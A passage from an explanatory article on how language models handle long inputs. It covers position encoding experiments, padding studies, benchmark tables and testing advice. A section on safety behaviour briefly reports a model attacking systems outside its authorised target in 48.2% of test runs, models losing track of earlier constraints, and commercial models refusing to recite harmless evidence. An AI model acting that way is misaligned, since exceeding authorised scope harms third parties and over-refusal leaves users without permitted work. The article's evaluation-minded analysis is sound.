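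These pairs may still be useful elsewhere in the model, since the experiment left them intact in the heads that focus on nearby text. The result seems to conflict with Oka and colleagues' finding that the slowest pairs contribute little. But Oka's team switched off only the rotation and kept the content match, while Chiang and Yogatama removed both. A slow pair can be essential for matching content even if its rotation hardly matters.

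### Diagnosing 49 task settings

Wu and colleagues built a tool, RoPE Profiler, to estimate which failure is the greater risk for a given task. It takes queries and keys the model computed during an ordinary test and recalculates their scores at every distance up to the input length. It uses the 5% of heads whose high-frequency share varies most between tasks, and samples words from the question and the context regardless of whether they matter for the answer.

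They applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 49 settings, each a task at a particular length or difficulty, with 2,211 examples per model. For each model, they ranked the settings by resistance to reversal, $r_S$, and by sensitivity to position, $r_P$, with rank 1 as the best. They combined the ranks into

$$w_S=\frac12+\frac{r_S-r_P}{2\times48}.$$

A value above one half means the setting ranks worse on reversal than on insensitivity. It does not show that reversal is common there or that it causes wrong answers.

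Reasoning tasks, such as tracking where people and objects are, tended towards reversal, while retrieving facts under several keys tended towards insensitivity. The two models' orderings had a rank correlation of 0.658, and the researchers conclude from this that the tool captures intrinsic properties of the tasks. One exception was the task of finding the item just before or after a target in a list, whose three settings ranked in the top three for reversal in Qwen but between 34th and 38th in Llama.

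Input length explains part of the agreement. Fifteen tasks appeared at exactly two lengths, and the longer version had the higher $w_S$ for all 15 in Qwen and for 13 in Llama. On the task of finding an object's location, Qwen's $w_S$ rose from 0.375 at 8K tokens to 0.740 at 16K. Task type probably matters too, because at 8K the multi-key tasks mostly had lower values than the tracking tasks in both models.

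Errors on positional tasks can also have causes unrelated to long windows. *The Position Curse* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 usually misidentifies the second-to-last line of a two-line code snippet.

### Weakening or strengthening the fast pairs

To test whether the diagnosis can be used to improve a model, Wu and colleagues changed the fast pairs in selected heads without further training. In settings that tended towards reversal, they weakened or removed these pairs' contribution to the score, or froze their rotation. In the other settings, they strengthened the contribution. They first tried three versions of the change per setting in 5% of the heads. Where none helped, they tried four more in 10% of the heads.

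The best version raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen (from 1 to 6 correct answers out of 25 on counting objects) and up to 25 in Llama (from 0 to 3 out of 12 on finding adjacent list items). With the best version, accuracy improved in 31 of 49 settings for Qwen and 32 of 49 for Llama.

These figures overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the best version on the same examples they used to measure the gain. They call the search exploratory and say that anyone choosing a version for deployment should evaluate it on held-out examples. Luck alone could produce many of the improvements. If each of three versions had an independent 20% chance of beating the original by luck, at least one would do so in 49% of settings. The first round improved 49% of settings in Qwen and 53% in Llama.

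A fairer estimate is the average effect of applying one version to every setting in its group. The next table gives this average in percentage points, calculated from the first-round results.

| Change to the fast pairs | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation frozen | −0.5 | +2.4 |
| Contribution removed | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Contribution halved | −1.2 | +1.7 |
| Contribution × 1.5 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
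| Contribution × 2 | −0.8 | −20.4 |
| Contribution × 2.5 | −1.0 | −37.3 |

The large gains disappear. In Qwen, the losses from weakening the fast pairs came from the three adjacent-item settings. On the shortest lists, accuracy fell from 6 correct answers out of 12 to 3 or 4, as expected if the model needs fast pairs to locate neighbours. The diagnosis had assigned these settings to the wrong treatment, at least for this model. Without them, weakening or freezing the fast pairs raised Qwen's average by 1 to 3 points.

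Wu and colleagues tested each setting only in its assigned direction, not the opposite one, so their results cannot show whether the diagnosis usually picks the better direction.

The most convincing gain comes from the setting with the most examples (150), where the model had to name the first, second or third topic of a conversation. Multiplying the fast pairs' contribution by 1.5 raised accuracy from 58% to 65% in Qwen (10 more correct answers) and from 74% to 80% in Llama (9 more). Multiplying it by 2.5 also gave 65% in Qwen, but Llama scored zero.

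## How far to trust a model on longer inputs

The experiments described so far mostly took models past their training length or altered their attention. Most users use an unaltered model within the context window its developer advertises, and may expect it to solve a problem as well in a long input as in a short one. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by adding padding to short problems. Accuracy fell even when the model could still recite the problem word for word.

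### Padding a short problem

Each problem has a block of evidence, which contains everything needed for the answer, and a question. The evidence comes first, the question last, and the padding between them. There were four tasks:

- adding up three of 50 listed variables
- school maths problems from GSM8K, with the worked steps included in the evidence
- multiple-choice questions from MMLU
- Python functions from HumanEval, which the model writes from a description

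The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, with an advertised window of 128K tokens, and Mistral 7B v0.3, with 32K. In separate runs, the researchers asked each model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

Llama recited 97% of the MMLU problems exactly both without padding and with 30,000 tokens of essays as padding, but the padding lowered its accuracy from 63% to 39%. On variable sums, 7,500 tokens of essays lowered exact recitation from 100% to 92% and accuracy from 96% to 37%. Even if every new recitation failure had caused a wrong answer, those failures would explain only 8 of the 59 percentage points of accuracy lost.

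Retrieval was not perfect in every case, despite the paper's title. At 30,000 tokens, Mistral's score for reciting MMLU problems fell by 28.9 points, more than its accuracy in answering them, so failed retrieval could explain the entire drop in accuracy.

Du and colleagues then made the padding less distracting. In one version, they replaced the essays with whitespace. In another, they masked the padding so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, which kept their original positions. In a further test, they put the whitespace before the evidence, so the evidence was right next to the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of padding.

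| Model and task | Essays between | Whitespace between | Masked between | Whitespace before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral, variable sums | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
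| Mistral, MMLU | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

The researchers ran each experiment once, and Mistral's GSM8K score without padding ranged from 64.2% to 70.6% across experiments. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but most of the drops are far larger.

### Length, distance and competing tokens

The paper concludes that length alone harms performance. The masked and whitespace-before tests change different things, however, and "length" covers both.

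Masked padding adds no tokens that compete for attention, so neither distraction nor attention dilution can explain the loss. Both models use RoPE, so the relevant change is the greater distance from the question to the evidence and to the start of the text, where the attention sink usually is. All these distances are within the advertised context windows. Du and colleagues suspect that the models are biased towards positions common in training, the same imbalance that STRING tries to avoid.

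When whitespace comes before the evidence, the distance from question to evidence stays the same, but the question's attention is divided among 30,000 more tokens and the question is farther from the start of the text. Accuracy still fell on every task, though usually by less than with whitespace between the evidence and the question.

One useful missing control is to put masked padding before the whole prompt. This should leave a RoPE model's answers unchanged apart from rounding errors, because every distance between visible tokens stays the same. A drop in accuracy would point to a fault in the masking or to numerical error.

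Masking may also disturb the model in ways that long text does not. Llama's scores fell at least as much with masked padding as with visible whitespace on all four tasks, and on HumanEval they fell 50 points with masking, compared with 32 with whitespace. At the start of the question, the closest visible token is 30,000 places back, so heads that normally attend to the previous token face a gap that does not occur in ordinary training text.

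Part of the loss may not grow with length. On MMLU, Llama lost 11.5 points with 3,750 tokens of whitespace, more than half of what it lost with 30,000. The researchers tested no shorter padding, so a few hundred tokens might have caused some of this loss.

The recitation test also measures an easier form of retrieval than the problems require. When a model copies a text, each copied word helps it find the next. With the MMLU prompt, the model had to answer with the option number alone, so it could not copy the evidence first. A model can therefore pass the recitation test and still fail to combine the right information in a single step.

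But one of the paper's examples shows a failure after retrieval. The problem sets x1 to 100, x2 to x1, and x3 to x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, then wrote a few lines later that it could not find x3 because it lacked the value of x2.

### Larger models and a partial remedy

Three commercial models of the time handled whitespace better. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MMLU and 3.1 on HumanEval, but still answered every variable sum correctly. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU and gained 6.2 on GSM8K.

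With padding, Claude's MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. (The paper gives the version as 3.5 in one place and 3.7 in another.) Weaker reasoning alone cannot explain a score below chance. Claude probably often declined to answer or did not give the bare option number the prompt required. If so, padding disrupted instruction-following more than knowledge. Claude's results for variable sums are identical to its HumanEval results, probably because of a copying error, so they provide no evidence.

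As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant text and then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only the recited text. With 26,250 tokens of essays added as padding, this raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy without padding, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a few points of the gain probably come from something other than the shorter input.

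GPT-4o gained less on the two question-answering tasks in RULER. On the harder task, its score rose from 68.4 to 72.4 at 32K tokens and from 63.2 to 65.4 at 128K. On the easier task, its score at 128K stayed at 88.2. Even at 4K tokens, where there is little to shorten, both scores rose by about two points.

The remedy depends on finding the right text. The researchers left the two smaller models out of the RULER test because failed retrieval made them do worse than when they answered directly. The remedy also suits problems where only a small amount of text is relevant better than tasks such as comparing every chapter of a book.

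### Advertised and usable length

An advertised window is the number of tokens a model accepts. How much of it is usable depends on the task and on how much loss the user can tolerate. If $A(n)$ is accuracy at length $n$ and $A(n_0)$ is accuracy on a short version of the same task, the usable length for a tolerance $\tau$ is

$$L_\tau=\max\{L:\;A(n)\ge\tau A(n_0)\ \text{for all } n_0\le n\le L\}.$$

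For Llama with essay padding and $\tau=0.9$, this length is between 7,500 and 15,000 tokens on GSM8K and below 7,500 on the other three tasks, although the advertised window is 128K. An and colleagues found that the same model could retrieve planted numbers up to about 90,000 tokens, so a retrieval test would not have revealed these limits.

The models in Du's experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones do much better. Developers often report MRCR v2, a test based on a long conversation with several nearly identical requests, such as eight for a poem on the same subject. The model must reproduce the reply to one of them, for example the third, so it has to keep track of order as well as match the subject.

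GraphWalks tests reasoning over several steps, using a prompt that lists the links of a large network. In the "parents" task, the model names every node that links directly to a given node, which takes one round of matching. In the breadth-first search task, it names the nodes a certain number of links away from a given node, so each round depends on the previous one. The F1 score combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it found.

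In the next table, the GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) and CodingFleet compiled the other MRCR scores. Agentpedia reports the GraphWalks scores from Anthropic's June 2026 system card.

| Model | Test | Score at shorter length | Score at longer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, 8 requests | 100.0 (256K–512K) | 96.3 (512K–1M) |
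| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, 8 requests | 91.5 (256K–512K) | 73.8 (512K–1M) |
| GPT-5.5 | MRCR v2, 8 requests | – | 74.0 (512K–1M) |
| GPT-5.4 | MRCR v2, 8 requests | – | 36.6 (512K–1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MRCR v2, 8 requests | – | 76 (1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | MRCR v2, 8 requests | – | 32.2 (512K–1M) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MRCR v2, 8 requests | – | 24.5 (1M) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, search | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |
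| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, search | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 on retrieval from inputs of more than half a million tokens, up from 36.6 for GPT-5.4, which was released half a year earlier, in March 2026. OpenAI's announcement does not describe the new model's position encoding, so readers cannot attribute the gain to any of the mechanisms discussed in earlier sections. Longer training texts could also have produced it.

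Reasoning over several steps still gets worse on longer inputs. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the parents task but 79.4 on the search task. Its shortfall from a perfect search score more than doubled between 256K and a million tokens. Some of that increase may come from a harder search, because the longer prompt also contains a larger network.

All the models in the MRCR rows have advertised windows of about a million tokens, yet their scores near that length range from 24.5 to 96.3. A newer version can also do worse than an older one. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6, although the two scores cover slightly different lengths. For the strongest models of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of a million tokens, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists one of 1,050,000, of which the input can take up 922,000. The scores of these models'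 predecessors are encouraging but do not establish how accurate the new versions are at those lengths.

An average over a range of lengths can also hide the length at which a model starts to fail. If the test inputs are spread evenly from 512K to 1,024K tokens, a score of 73.8 could mean that the model gets about three quarters of the answer right at every length, or that it answers perfectly up to about 890K and gets nothing right beyond that. OpenAI also reports the best result across reasoning effort settings, so a user who chooses a lower setting may get worse results.

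Smaller open models have more trouble at shorter lengths. Google's Gemma 4 models use a form of partial rotation in the layers that attend to the whole input, according to Hugging Face's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*. At 128K tokens, the card lists MRCR averages from 66.4% down to 13.5% for the models it compares. The 31-billion-parameter model scores highest, while the 26- and 12-billion-parameter models reach 44.1% and 43.4%, as OraCore's *Gemma 4 brings 256K context to open models* reports. These models share an approach to position, so size and training must account for much of the difference.

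### Long agent sessions

An agent that works for hours on a software project can produce more text than fits in its context window. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens and improves its output by using its own notes. Its window holds one million tokens, so the model never attends to the whole of such a session at once. Success therefore depends on the notes as well as on how the model handles distant positions.

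Many systems instead use compaction, in which the model summarises the session when the window fills up and continues from the summary. OpenAI warns that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. Its Codex coding tool therefore lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes across windows and search the earlier ones. Like Du's remedy, this replaces a long input with a shorter one, and the difficulty becomes choosing what to keep. OpenAI gives no success rates by session length, so the benefit is hard to measure.

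### Safety behaviour on long inputs

Developers also measure whether models stay within their instructions. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards attacked systems outside the authorised target in 48.2% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. On a set of computer tasks designed to provoke harmful mistakes, the failure rate fell from 22.0% to 2.4%. OpenAI does not break down either result by input length, and its long-context scores measure only retrieval, so the two sets of results cannot be combined into a failure rate at, for example, 500,000 tokens.

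Whether such rates hold on long inputs probably depends on where the relevant information is. If a user makes a harmful request at the end of a long document, the model can recognise it from the nearby text. But a rule stated once at the start of a session is, like the evidence in Du's experiments, far from the point where the model must use it. Those experiments suggest that a model could quote such a rule correctly and still fail to apply it. They tested maths, coding and exam questions, so extending the result to rules is an inference, and safety training might make rules more robust than ordinary facts.

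Some observations support the same conclusion but don't include rates. OpenAI says that its earlier models sometimes treated a user's later messages as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints, and that GPT-6 Astra does this less. Compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, adds another risk because a restriction left out of the summary is no longer in the model's input.

Long inputs may also make models refuse harmless requests. Du and colleagues skipped the recitation test for the commercial models because these occasionally refused to recite the evidence from a long input. They did not report how often this happened or compare the refusal rate with that for short inputs.

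A developer or a large customer could measure this directly by repeating the same safety test at several lengths. If a model fails in none of $n$ independent trials, its true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure at each length. At the prices TrustList gives for GPT-6.2 Astra, the input for 300 trials of 500,000 tokens each would cost about $2,400.

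### Internal warning signs

Tests like these need known right answers, which users don't have for most real documents. Measurements of the model's internal activity could help because they don't require those answers. They can also help developers choose a remedy, since sharpening the softmax helps when attention is diluted but not when it ranks tokens wrongly.

Three measurements from the earlier experiments seem promising, but each has known exceptions:

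- **Sink weight.** The first token's share of attention collapsed in Llama 3 past its training length, but gated attention keeps it low even in models that work well, so a low value means different things in different designs.
- **Attention entropy.** Among Xinying Hu's small models, native sparse attention had steadier entropy at 32K tokens than HiLS with T5 biases, but retrieved far fewer facts. An alarm based on entropy would have flagged the wrong one.
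- **Probe error.** In the same HiLS model, position probes got worse at lengths where retrieval was still nearly perfect.

These measurements come from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and mostly from lengths beyond training. Du found failures within the advertised window but did not record sink weight, entropy or probe error, so it is unknown whether any of them changed. Customers of commercial models usually can't see attention weights, which leaves such monitoring to developers.

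To validate a warning sign, researchers would have to set a threshold using some models and tasks, then test whether it predicts individual failures on others. The sign would need to be quite accurate to be useful. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the sign flags 80% of the wrong answers but also 10% of the right ones. It then flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so about 70% of the flags are false alarms. That might be good enough for deciding which answers to check again, but an answer would not be trustworthy just because it wasn't flagged.

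### Checks before relying on a long input

For now, the evidence supports testing the model's answers directly:

- Test the exact model version at the length of use, with the same reasoning effort and the same method of compaction or note-taking. Run short versions of the same problems for comparison.
- Place the key fact at the start, in the middle and near the end. To separate distance from competition, also lengthen the input while keeping the fact next to the question.
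- Include tasks that require counting or several dependent steps as well as matching, because a model can do one of these well and fail at another.
- Repeat any instruction or safety test that matters at several lengths, with the rule stated only at the start.
- Do not rely on perplexity or on finding a single planted fact, because a model can do well on either and still fail at the task.
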